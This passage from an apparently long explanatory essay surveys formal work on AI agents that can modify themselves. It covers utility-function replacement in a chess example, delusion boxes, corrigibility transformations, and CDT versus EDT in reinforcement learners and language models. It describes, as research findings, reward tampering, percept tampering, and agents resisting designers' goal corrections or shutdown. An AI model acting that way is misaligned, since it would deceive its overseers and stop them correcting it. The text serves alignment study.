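Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that plays through a text interface. Its designers reward it for winning, but a bug lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, for illustration, that each step is one game, that γ is 0.9, and that the program wins 80% of its games when it plays to win. If it enters the command, it will play the current game as usual but lose every later game, because its new utility function gives all moves the same value.

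| Valuation | Keep the utility function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 |

The hedonistic program replaces its utility function, the realistic one keeps it, and the ignorant one is indifferent between the two. Replacing the function is worth 0.8 by the designers' intended standard, whichever program does it.

### Why two of the three are unsafe

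The result for hedonistic agents is general. Let π* be a policy that always chooses the utility function that returns 1. Then for any policy π and any history h,

V_he(π, h) ≤ V_he(π*, h) = 1/(1 − γ)

Every step under π* gets the maximum score of 1, so no policy can do better. The same result holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its own behaviour, so the chess program would enter the command even while predicting that it would then lose every game.

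It is less clear what such an agent does next. Everitt and colleagues worry that it might care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. Alternatively, it might be indifferent to being shut down. They don't work out which conditions lead to each result.

For ignorant agents, let π and π̃ be two policies that differ only in the successor they choose after h. If the available policies all ignore past modifications, then

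V_ig(π̃, h) = V_ig(π, h)

The agent does the same thing in the world under either policy, so it expects the same percepts. It also expects to take the same later actions and scores them by the same function, so the corresponding terms in the two sums are equal. An ignorant agent therefore has no reason to change itself or to avoid doing so. The danger is that it will change itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer, which counts as a change of policy in their model.

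### Why a realistic agent's successors serve its original goal

Suppose that the agent starts with a policy π_1 that is optimal by the realistic valuation. Write Q_re(h, A) for the realistic value, by its original utility function u_1, of taking action A after history h. Then for every later step, and every history h that the agent actually reaches,

Q_re(h, π_t(h)) = Q_re(h, π_1(h))

Whatever policy the agent has adopted by step t, that policy's choice is as good under the original utility function as the original policy's choice would have been.

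The proof works forward one step at a time. When the agent does a in the world and chooses π′ as its successor, the value of this is

Σ_e ρ(e | h, a) · [ u_1(hae) + γ · V(π′, hae) ]

where ρ(e | h, a) is the probability it gives to percept e, hae is the history extended by a and e, and V(π′, hae) is the value, by u_1, of handing control to π′ at that point. Suppose π′ would act worse than π_1 after some percept. It can't act better than π_1 after any other, because π_1 is optimal. The model gives every percept a positive probability, so the sum is smaller for π′ than for π_1. An agent that has chosen optimally so far won't choose π′. Its actual successor will therefore also choose optimally, and the argument applies again at the next step.

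The theorem doesn't rule out all changes. A realistic agent may rewrite its code to run faster, or make pointless changes that leave its behaviour as good as before. Its successor may have terrible plans for chess positions that could arise only from a move it will never make.

Everitt and colleagues admit that it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents perform well as measured by u_1, since that is what they maximise. The theorem also shows that the agents' successors perform well by the same measure. It does not protect against an agent that tampers with its percepts instead of its goals. The realistic chess program won't set its utility to 1, but if its utility depends on the reward it receives, it might alter the chess software to report a win after every game.

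Goal preservation can also be unwelcome. If the designers got u_1 wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people want may modify itself to stop learning. An agent designed to try unpromising actions to learn more about the world may remove this habit because it usually lowers expected utility.

### Hibbard's earlier result

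Four years earlier, Hibbard (2012) had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions*, which addresses agents that tamper with their percepts. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had argued that many kinds of agent would use a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with whatever it likes. Hibbard's solution was for the agent to learn a model of its environment and compute its utility from the state of that model, not directly from its observations.

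In one of his examples, the agent gains utility by predicting a variable that it can observe directly and that can change value every four steps. If it keeps watching, it predicts correctly on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it uses the delusion box, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it does not use the box.

This raised the question of whether the agent might get round the safeguard by rewriting its utility function. Hibbard proved that it wouldn't. In his model, a policy π maps each history to an action and a next policy, and π* is the policy that always chooses the best such pair by its own valuation. His result is that for every history h there is an action a such that

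π*(h) = ⟨a, π*⟩

so the agent always chooses itself as its successor. If some other policy π′ were strictly better, it would have to be better after some particular observation. It would then make a more valuable choice at that point than π* makes, which is impossible because π* always makes the most valuable choice available. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent computes its utility, so it isn't limited to Hibbard's model-based agents.

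Hibbard assumed that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can't read or write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. He defended the last assumption by asking why an agent would go to the effort of changing for no gain. But as Everitt and colleagues point out, this assumption makes his result hold for ignorant agents too. An ignorant agent never expects to gain by changing, so if it breaks ties in favour of staying the same, it never changes. Their own theorem holds without this assumption. The realistic agent can break ties in any way, and its changes are still harmless.

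### What the proofs assume

The chess program shows what happens when an agent lacks foresight or doesn't evaluate by its present utilities. The realistic theorem also requires that the utility function take no account of modifications, so that the agent neither likes nor dislikes change as such. Tom, the gambler who hated wanting to gamble, violates this assumption. So would a chess program whose designers gave it a bonus for entering the command. By the realistic valuation, entering the command loses it 8 − 0.8 = 7.2, so it would do so if the bonus were worth more than that. Designers could also discourage changes by penalising them. Everitt and colleagues consider it an advantage of their theorem that no such penalty is needed, because a penalty might also deter useful changes, such as faster code.

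The agent must also expect the same percepts after a given move, whichever successor it chooses. This rules out the opera house's donation to the clinic, which Nadia would receive only if she took the job. It also rules out cases where people treat an agent differently because of what it wants. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in their *AGI Safety Literature Review*, note that an agent may have reason to change its goals so that it always honours contracts, since others will then be more willing to make deals with it.

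Foresight is a demanding assumption, since the agent has to know which of its actions would change it and how. It can't always compute this. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of properties and ways of rewriting programs, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program that has the property will keep it after its next rewrite. Many particular rewrites may still be easy to check.

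The theorem also assumes that the agent optimises perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if it makes small mistakes. Suppose its choices can fall short of the best by up to ε. By step t, self-modification may have cost it as much as

min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

in future value, up to a constant factor. The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. A change that does its damage at step t looks cheap from step 1, after t − 1 rounds of discounting, but it costs the full amount when step t arrives. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the formula reaches its maximum of 10 at step 67, so an agent that never made a choice more than a hundredth of a game worse than the best could end up losing everything.

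Mistaken aims and beliefs are less dangerous in this respect. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε, Tětek and colleagues put the greatest loss at 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 with the same numbers. For an error of the same size in its beliefs, their formula gives about 1.65. Neither loss grows over time, because the agent still protects the utility function and beliefs it has, so its mistakes don't build on one another. These are all worst cases, and they don't claim that every imperfect optimiser would decline so badly. But their result means that we can't assume a nearly perfect optimiser is nearly safe from drift.

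### Goals built to accept changes

The theorem allows for goals that don't lead an agent to resist correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to convert almost any goal into one that accepts updates from the agent's designers. The model treats the agent's goal as part of the state of the world, and the agent foresees that it will pursue whatever goal it has later, as a realistic agent does.

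Suppose that the chess program's future is worth 8 by its present goal if it keeps that goal, and 3 if it accepts an update. It could also stop its designers from sending the update, but doing so would reduce the 8 to 7. Hudson first gives the program the ability to refuse updates without losing any value, so that it has no reason to give up value to block them. The new goal then scores each action by what it would have been worth, under the old goal, if the program had refused the update, and adds a small bonus for accepting, say 0.1.

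| Action | Old goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Play on, refuse the update | 8 | 8 |
| Play on, accept it | 3 | 8.1 |
| Pay to block it, with refusal as a backup | 7 | 7 |
| Pay to block it, but accept any that arrives | 7 | 8.1 − 1 = 7.1 |

The program now does best by continuing to play and accepting the update. It receives its score when it selects an action and gives no weight to later steps, so the coming change of goal doesn't affect its choice. Hudson proves that this works for any goal that places no value on which goals the agent has, and that until an update arrives, the program does as well by the old goal as it would have without the conversion. However, the new goal gives the program no reason to avoid blocking updates when it can block them without lowering its score.

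This is consistent with the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, because the new goal rewards the agent for accepting changes and ignores the future. A realistic agent with the old goal would not adopt the new one if it expected an unwelcome update, since the new goal would allow that update. Its designers would have to install the new goal before the agent could refuse it.

### The assumption that makes CDT and EDT agree

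Everitt and colleagues don't discuss CDT or EDT in their paper on self-modification, but we can work out where the choice between them would matter. Their agent's beliefs are the probabilities ρ(e | h, a) of each percept after each action. CDT and EDT can both use these probabilities because the model is dualistic. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines dualism as the assumption that an agent influences its environment only through its actions, and that the environment has no other information about the agent. Under this assumption, the agent's choice can be correlated with the environment only through the choice's effects.

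To drop this assumption, add a hidden state s that the agent's choice doesn't affect but may be evidence about. Suppose for simplicity that the next percept will reveal s. When the agent does a and chooses π′ as its successor, the weight on percept e in the proof is no longer just ρ(e | h, a). It becomes

EDT: Σ_s P(s | h, a, π′) · P(e | s, h, a)

CDT: Σ_s P(s | h) · P(e | s, h, a)

The proof shows that a bad successor does no better than π_1 after any percept and worse after at least one, and concludes from this that it does worse on average. That step requires each percept to have the same weight for both successors. It is still valid under CDT, where the weights don't depend on π′. Under EDT they do, so a successor that is worse after every percept can have the higher average, because choosing it makes the good percepts more likely.

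For example, suppose that half of all chess programs run on faulty hardware, and that a program will see the result of a hardware check just after it decides whether to make a minor change to its utility function. By its present utilities, its games are then worth:

| | Keep | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Sound hardware | 8 | 7 |
| Faulty hardware | 3 | 2 |

Changing costs it 1 either way. But the fault also makes programs cling to their goals, so 90% of programs with sound hardware make the change, compared with 10% of those with faulty hardware. Then

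V(change) = 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.5

V(keep) = 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.5

while CDT uses 0.5 throughout and gives 4.5 for changing and 5.5 for keeping. The program is realistic under both theories, since it judges everything by its present utility function and foresees what the change would do. Only under EDT does it give up its goal.

The proof fails at the same point in the version of Petra's pill with transparent boxes and an earlier prediction. Taking the pill leaves her with $1,000 less whatever she sees in the boxes, but it raises her probability of seeing the million from 1% to 99%. If the predictor makes its forecast after she decides about the pill, the weights depend on her decision under CDT as well, because her decision affects what the predictor does. The assumption that percepts do not depend on modifications then fails for both theories, and both recommend the pill.

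An evidentialist could use the tickle defence to object that the hardware example is irrelevant to the theorem, which is about perfect optimisers. A program that knows its own utility function, and knows that it will choose the best successor, learns nothing about its hardware from its choice. As with the ten copies, this defence fails if something else would match the program's choice regardless of the program's motives.

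Some recent work on ideal agents gives up dualism. The usual starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every environment that a computer program could generate and favours the simpler ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI is not computable, so if the environment contains another AIXI, the true environment isn't among those the agent considers.

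*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a version of AIXI that treats its own actions as further data for its hypotheses to explain. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to the hypotheses under which that action was likely. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory, in contrast to the explicitly causal beliefs of ordinary AIXI. Their agent doesn't choose its own successor, but if it did, the choice would shift the weights on its hypotheses, and the proof that realistic agents preserve their goals would no longer apply.

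The change also makes learning harder. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if an adversary picks the actions, their agent can fail to learn even an environment in which every percept repeats the last action. They don't know whether this could happen when the agent picks its own actions. If they rescale the agent's beliefs so that the probabilities sum to one, it learns any deterministic environment.

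## Causal and evidential evaluation over many steps and in trained systems

The chess program with possibly faulty hardware made one choice and saw one result, but a program that can rewrite itself keeps making choices, any of which could be evidence about its hardware. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt and colleagues extend both theories to a series of choices, and find one natural way to do this for CDT and two ways for EDT.

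### Three formulas

Their agent has a fixed lifetime and follows a policy π. At each step it takes an action a and receives a percept e with utility u(e). A hidden state s, such as the condition of the hardware, may influence both the percepts and the agent's own actions. The value of taking a after history h is the expected utility of the next percept plus the value of everything after it:

Action-evidential: V(h, a) = Σ_e P(e | h, a) · [u(e) + V(hae)]

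Policy-evidential: V(h, a) = Σ_e P(e | h, a, π) · [u(e) + V(hae)]

Causal: V(h, a) = Σ_e P(e | h, do(a)) · [u(e) + V(hae)]

Here hae is the history h extended by a and e, and V(hae) is the value of continuing from there under π. The rules differ only in how the agent predicts the next percept. An action-evidential agent conditions on its next action. A policy-evidential agent also conditions on the actions π prescribes at every later step. In the causal rule, do(a) means that the agent treats its action as set to a from outside, ignoring whatever normally influences its choice, so the action is no evidence about s. The probability of the hidden state is therefore P(s | h, a) under the action-evidential rule, P(s | h, a, π) under the policy-evidential rule and P(s | h) under the causal rule.

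CDT has only one version here, because intervening to set a later action gives the agent no evidence about an earlier percept. Under all three rules, the agent considers only policies that it would carry out, as a sophisticated chooser does.

### The doctor and the kitten

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has a 50% chance of carrying a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and causes an illness worth −10. The agent can see a doctor, which is worth −4 and removes the parasite. Without a doctor's visit, a healthy agent meets a kitten, while an infected agent has an 80% chance of falling ill at once and otherwise meets the kitten and falls ill later. Petting the kitten is worth 1. Infected agents pet it 80% of the time and healthy agents 20% of the time. Infected and healthy agents are equally likely to see the doctor.

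An evidential agent that met the kitten would leave it alone, because petting it would be a strong sign of infection. Among agents that skip the doctor, meet the kitten and don't pet it, only 1 in 21 is infected, so this situation is worth −10/21.

An action-evidential agent that is deciding whether to skip the doctor looks only at that decision, which tells it nothing about the parasite. It expects to fall ill at once with probability 2/5, so skipping is worth

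2/5 × (−10) + 3/5 × (−10/21) = −30/7, or about −4.3

A policy-evidential agent already counts the fact that it would leave a kitten alone. This lowers its probability of falling ill at once to 10/31, and skipping is worth

10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21) = −110/31, or about −3.5

A causal agent would pet the kitten. It values skipping at −5 for the risk of illness plus 0.6 for the likely pleasure of petting.

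| Rule | Skip the doctor | See the doctor | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | −4.3 | −4 | See the doctor |
| Policy-evidential | −3.5 | −4 | Skip |
| Causal | −4.4 | −4 | See the doctor |

The probability of 10/31 depends on a technicality in the model. Even an agent that has already fallen ill makes a second choice, between two pointless actions, each with probability one half. The policy specifies one of them, which halves the weight of the histories in which the agent falls ill at once. Without this second choice, the probability would be 20/41, skipping would be worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor too. The formula therefore captures the idea behind it imperfectly. If the agent simply conditioned on being disposed to leave kittens alone, its probability of infection would be 0.2, and skipping would be worth −2.

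### When the next action is a preference change

Under the policy-evidential rule, a realistic agent also considers that how it expects to behave after changing its preferences may be evidence about the current state of the world.

For example, a program can adopt a taste for speed, which is worth 1 by its present preferences. Its hardware has a 50% chance of being faulty, which would be worth −10, and the program will find out whether it is just after deciding whether to adopt the taste. Later it will choose whether to skip a backup that makes no difference to anything it cares about. It foresees that it will skip the backup if it has adopted the taste and not otherwise. Faulty and sound programs are equally likely to adopt the taste, but 80% of faulty programs skip backups, compared with 20% of sound ones, whether or not they have adopted it.

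Under the action-evidential and causal rules, changing is worth 1 − 5 = −4 and not changing is worth −5, so the program should change. Under the policy-evidential rule, changing is worth 1 − 8 = −7 and not changing is worth −2. So the program refuses to change because of what its later self would do, even though skipping a backup wouldn't harm the hardware.

This advice assumes that skipping backups is still a symptom of the fault after the program has taken its preferences into account. If preferences alone determined whether a program skipped backups, skipping would be no evidence about the hardware, and all three rules would favour the change, with a value of −4 compared with −5 for not changing. This reasoning applies the tickle defence to the program's later self.

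The causal formula has its own problem when the results of a change arrive late, as they usually do. Under all three rules, an agent treats the actions already in its history as evidence. Suppose Owen decides about his treatment at the first step and at the second learns whether he is ill. If he accepts, that action is in his history when he works out the value of the second step, so the formula gives him an 80% chance of having the trait. Accepting is then worth −70 and declining −20, as under EDT. If he learned about the illness in the percept right after his decision, the values would be −40 and −50, as under CDT.

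A causal decision theorist should want the same advice in both cases, because the delay gives Owen no influence over the trait. The examples in the paper don't reveal the problem, since none of them has an informative action followed by a later step that matters. One repair is for the agent to treat its whole plan as set from outside when evaluating it, and to let only percepts change its confidence in s. Owen would then accept. Afterwards he would still think the trait 80% likely, and might buy health insurance he would have thought overpriced the day before.

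The paper's closest case to a preference change is a contract offered before Newcomb's problem. Signing costs $300,000 and commits the agent to pay another $2,000 if it takes both boxes, so the contract works much like Petra's pill when the boxes are sealed. Both kinds of evidential agent refuse to sign, and a causal agent signs if the predictor has not yet made its prediction.

How much a causal agent will give up to change itself depends on how well it can predict itself. Everitt and colleagues put the causal value of not signing the contract at $501,000, whereas Petra could expect only $11,000 without the pill. Their agent initially thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, and doesn't infer from its own plan to take both boxes that the predictor will have foreseen this. It would therefore pay at most $499,000 for a contract that Petra would value at $979,000.

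### What reinforcement learners settle on

Engineers don't usually program a trained system with any of these formulas. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat actions that were well rewarded. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines how such a program behaves if its rewards depend on its policy (the probabilities with which it chooses each action) as well as on the action it takes. In the paper's everyday example, other drivers may cut in front of a self-driving car more often if they know that cars of its type are timid, whatever that particular car does today.

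They study learners that keep a running estimate of the reward for each action. Such a learner mostly takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries others. In their version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box pays 10 if the opaque box is full and 0 if it is empty, and taking both pays 15 or 5. The box is full with probability p, where p is the learner's own probability of taking one box. The average reward is

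p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

so the best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But at any fixed p, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one. The learner's estimates come to reflect this, and it moves towards taking both boxes and earning 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing the actions with the highest estimates, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one where every action it still takes is best given that policy. The proof for Newcomb's problem requires the learner to keep trying both options. If it stops exploring early, it may settle on taking one box because it never finds out that taking both pays more.

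Whether this result favours CDT depends on what the predictor forecasts. If it forecasts the action with fixed accuracy, and the learner can't randomise unpredictably, the problem becomes an ordinary one for reinforcement learning. The average reward after taking one box is then what one-boxers get, which is the news value, so the learner comes to take one box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports an earlier experiment in which unmodified learners chose the action with the highest expected utility in both Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. Bell and colleagues also cite work showing that learners that assign values to whole policies, instead of single actions, end up with the policy that EDT favours.

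Their theorem also applies if one of the actions is Petra's pill, which removes the option of taking both boxes. If the predictor fills the box after seeing whether the learner took the pill, taking it leads to a reward of 10 and refusing it leads to 5, so the learner will come to take it. If the predictor responds only to the learner's policy, then under any fixed policy taking the pill lowers the reward by 5, and a learner that keeps exploring can't settle on taking it. CDT gave Petra the same answers.

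Some learners never converge on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that almost always takes the action it rates highest, and otherwise picks at random, can't follow that policy, so it can't converge. Learners that choose each action with probability proportional to an exponential function of its estimated value can converge in some of these problems. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo is less bad, they reliably learn to go there two-thirds of the time, which is also the best policy, as long as their randomness decreases slowly enough. But even these learners fail to converge in a three-action problem that Bell and colleagues constructed. Its only ratifiable policy is to choose each action equally often, and whenever a learner gets near that policy, the rewards it receives shift it away again.

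A learner may also keep switching between actions, staying with each one for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues observed this in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy as the learner, where a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds. They conjecture that the pattern continues forever but haven't proved it.

*Approval-directed agency* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that tries to maximise the score an overseer gives it. If the overseer scores each action by its expected utility, the agent's behaviour depends on both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to calculate the score. An evidential overseer could therefore reward a causal learner for acting on correlations.

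### What language models say

Language models have usually been trained on a great deal of text about Newcomb's problem. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions to test how well models reason about such problems and which theory their answers favour. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the current version, DTBench, has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test capability and have correct answers, which a second expert has checked. Random guessing would score 40% on them. The other 130 cover attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and have no agreed answer.

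The separation matters because a model can know what CDT recommends without agreeing with it. In the 2024 results, models that did better on the capability questions were more likely to favour taking one box, as were models that did better on a general knowledge test or in a public ranking based on users' votes. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic also found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

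This correlation doesn't show that better reasoning leads to EDT. More capable models may also have learned from more text by people who favour one-boxing. *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing* reported in 2025 that every model its author tried took one box. A reader noticed that some of the models called the predictor "Omega". Users of LessWrong, a forum where one-boxing is popular, often use that name, but most philosophers don't.

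*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, gave Newcomb's problem to seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box. The author then reduced the $1 million prize to $1,001. Of the six models that answered this version, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. The author suggests that models that switch weren't reasoning from principle.

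That seems wrong about EDT. If the predictor is 99% accurate, as DeepSeek assumed, then

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99

V(two boxes) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

so a consistent evidential agent should switch unless the predictor is more than 99.95% accurate. Grok got much the same figures and still took one box.

The author also asked about a gene that causes both smoking and cancer, a case with the same structure as Owen's treatment. Every model that answered would smoke. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends both taking one box and smoking, but an evidential agent would give the same answers if it accepted the tickle defence for smoking and rejected it for Newcomb's problem. These were single conversations, some in an account with saved preferences, so they are weak evidence about how consistent the models are.

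Models also prefer FDT to EDT in larger samples. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 samples. A benchmark that only scores whether answers agree with CDT or EDT can miss this preference, because FDT and EDT recommend the same choice in Newcomb's problem.

Some attitude questions also measure more than attitudes to decision theory. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's evaluation, discusses a question about whether an assistant must warn a user when it notices that her training program will make an agent behave more in line with CDT than EDT. Claude Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. The benchmark counts this as the CDT answer, but a model could favour EDT and still answer that the assistant has no duty to warn her.

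### What language models do

Kundu and colleagues tested behaviour by having nine models play a prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten choices at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

| Model | Effect of a rising similarity score |
|---|---|
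| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most (70% of the time) at a score of 80%, and not at all at 100% |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both actions throughout and cooperates slightly more as the score rises |

The six models in the first row behave roughly as EDT recommends. In their written reasoning, they mostly cite their own payoff, seldom the total for both players, and increasingly the idea that similar players will choose alike. Many treat the score as the probability that the other player makes the same choice. GPT 5.4 mini tends to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it can't influence, so it defects even when the score is 100%, as CDT recommends.

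Other results make it less likely that the models are applying a theory. An evidential agent should respond to a similarity score only to the extent that it is evidence about the other player's choice. Three of the models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some cooperated much less when the score measured differences instead of similarities. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that represented random noise.

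The Kimi study connects behaviour with stated opinions by changing the behaviour and measuring the opinions. It trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. For each prompt, the study sampled 16 answers, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

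Suppose that 12 of the 16 cooperate. A cooperator meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors and averages (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47. A defector meets 12 cooperators and averages 24/15 = 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training makes defecting more likely, although the model would get 1 every time if it always cooperated. Bell and colleagues had shown that, against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable only if neither player could gain by changing alone, and in this game only defection meets that condition. Their theorem is about learners that estimate the value of each action. This training worked differently, but it also pushed the model towards defection.

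After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy, the model said yes in 18 of 20 attempts, up from none before training. But its stated view still depended on how the question was worded. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it never said yes in 20 attempts.

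*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training designed to produce this effect cheaply, and says it is very unlikely that companies train models on games that directly mirror this setup. It also says that the size of the effect in realistic training with several agents is unknown. The result shows that training can change which theory a model follows and endorses. The model didn't choose the change, and nobody asked it beforehand whether it wanted one.

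None of these studies lets a system decide whether to change its own preferences, and there seems to be no published test in which that decision is evidence about something it doesn't cause. An experimenter could start with the case of the ten copies, offering a model the engineers' change and varying the stated probability that each of the other nine copies chooses as it does. A model following EDT should start declining when that probability rises above 61%, while one following CDT should accept at every probability. Because a model might refuse any change to its goals, the experimenter would also have to make the offer to a copy working alone, which should accept under either theory. The experimenter would also have to retrain the models that accepted, because otherwise the test would still measure only what they say.
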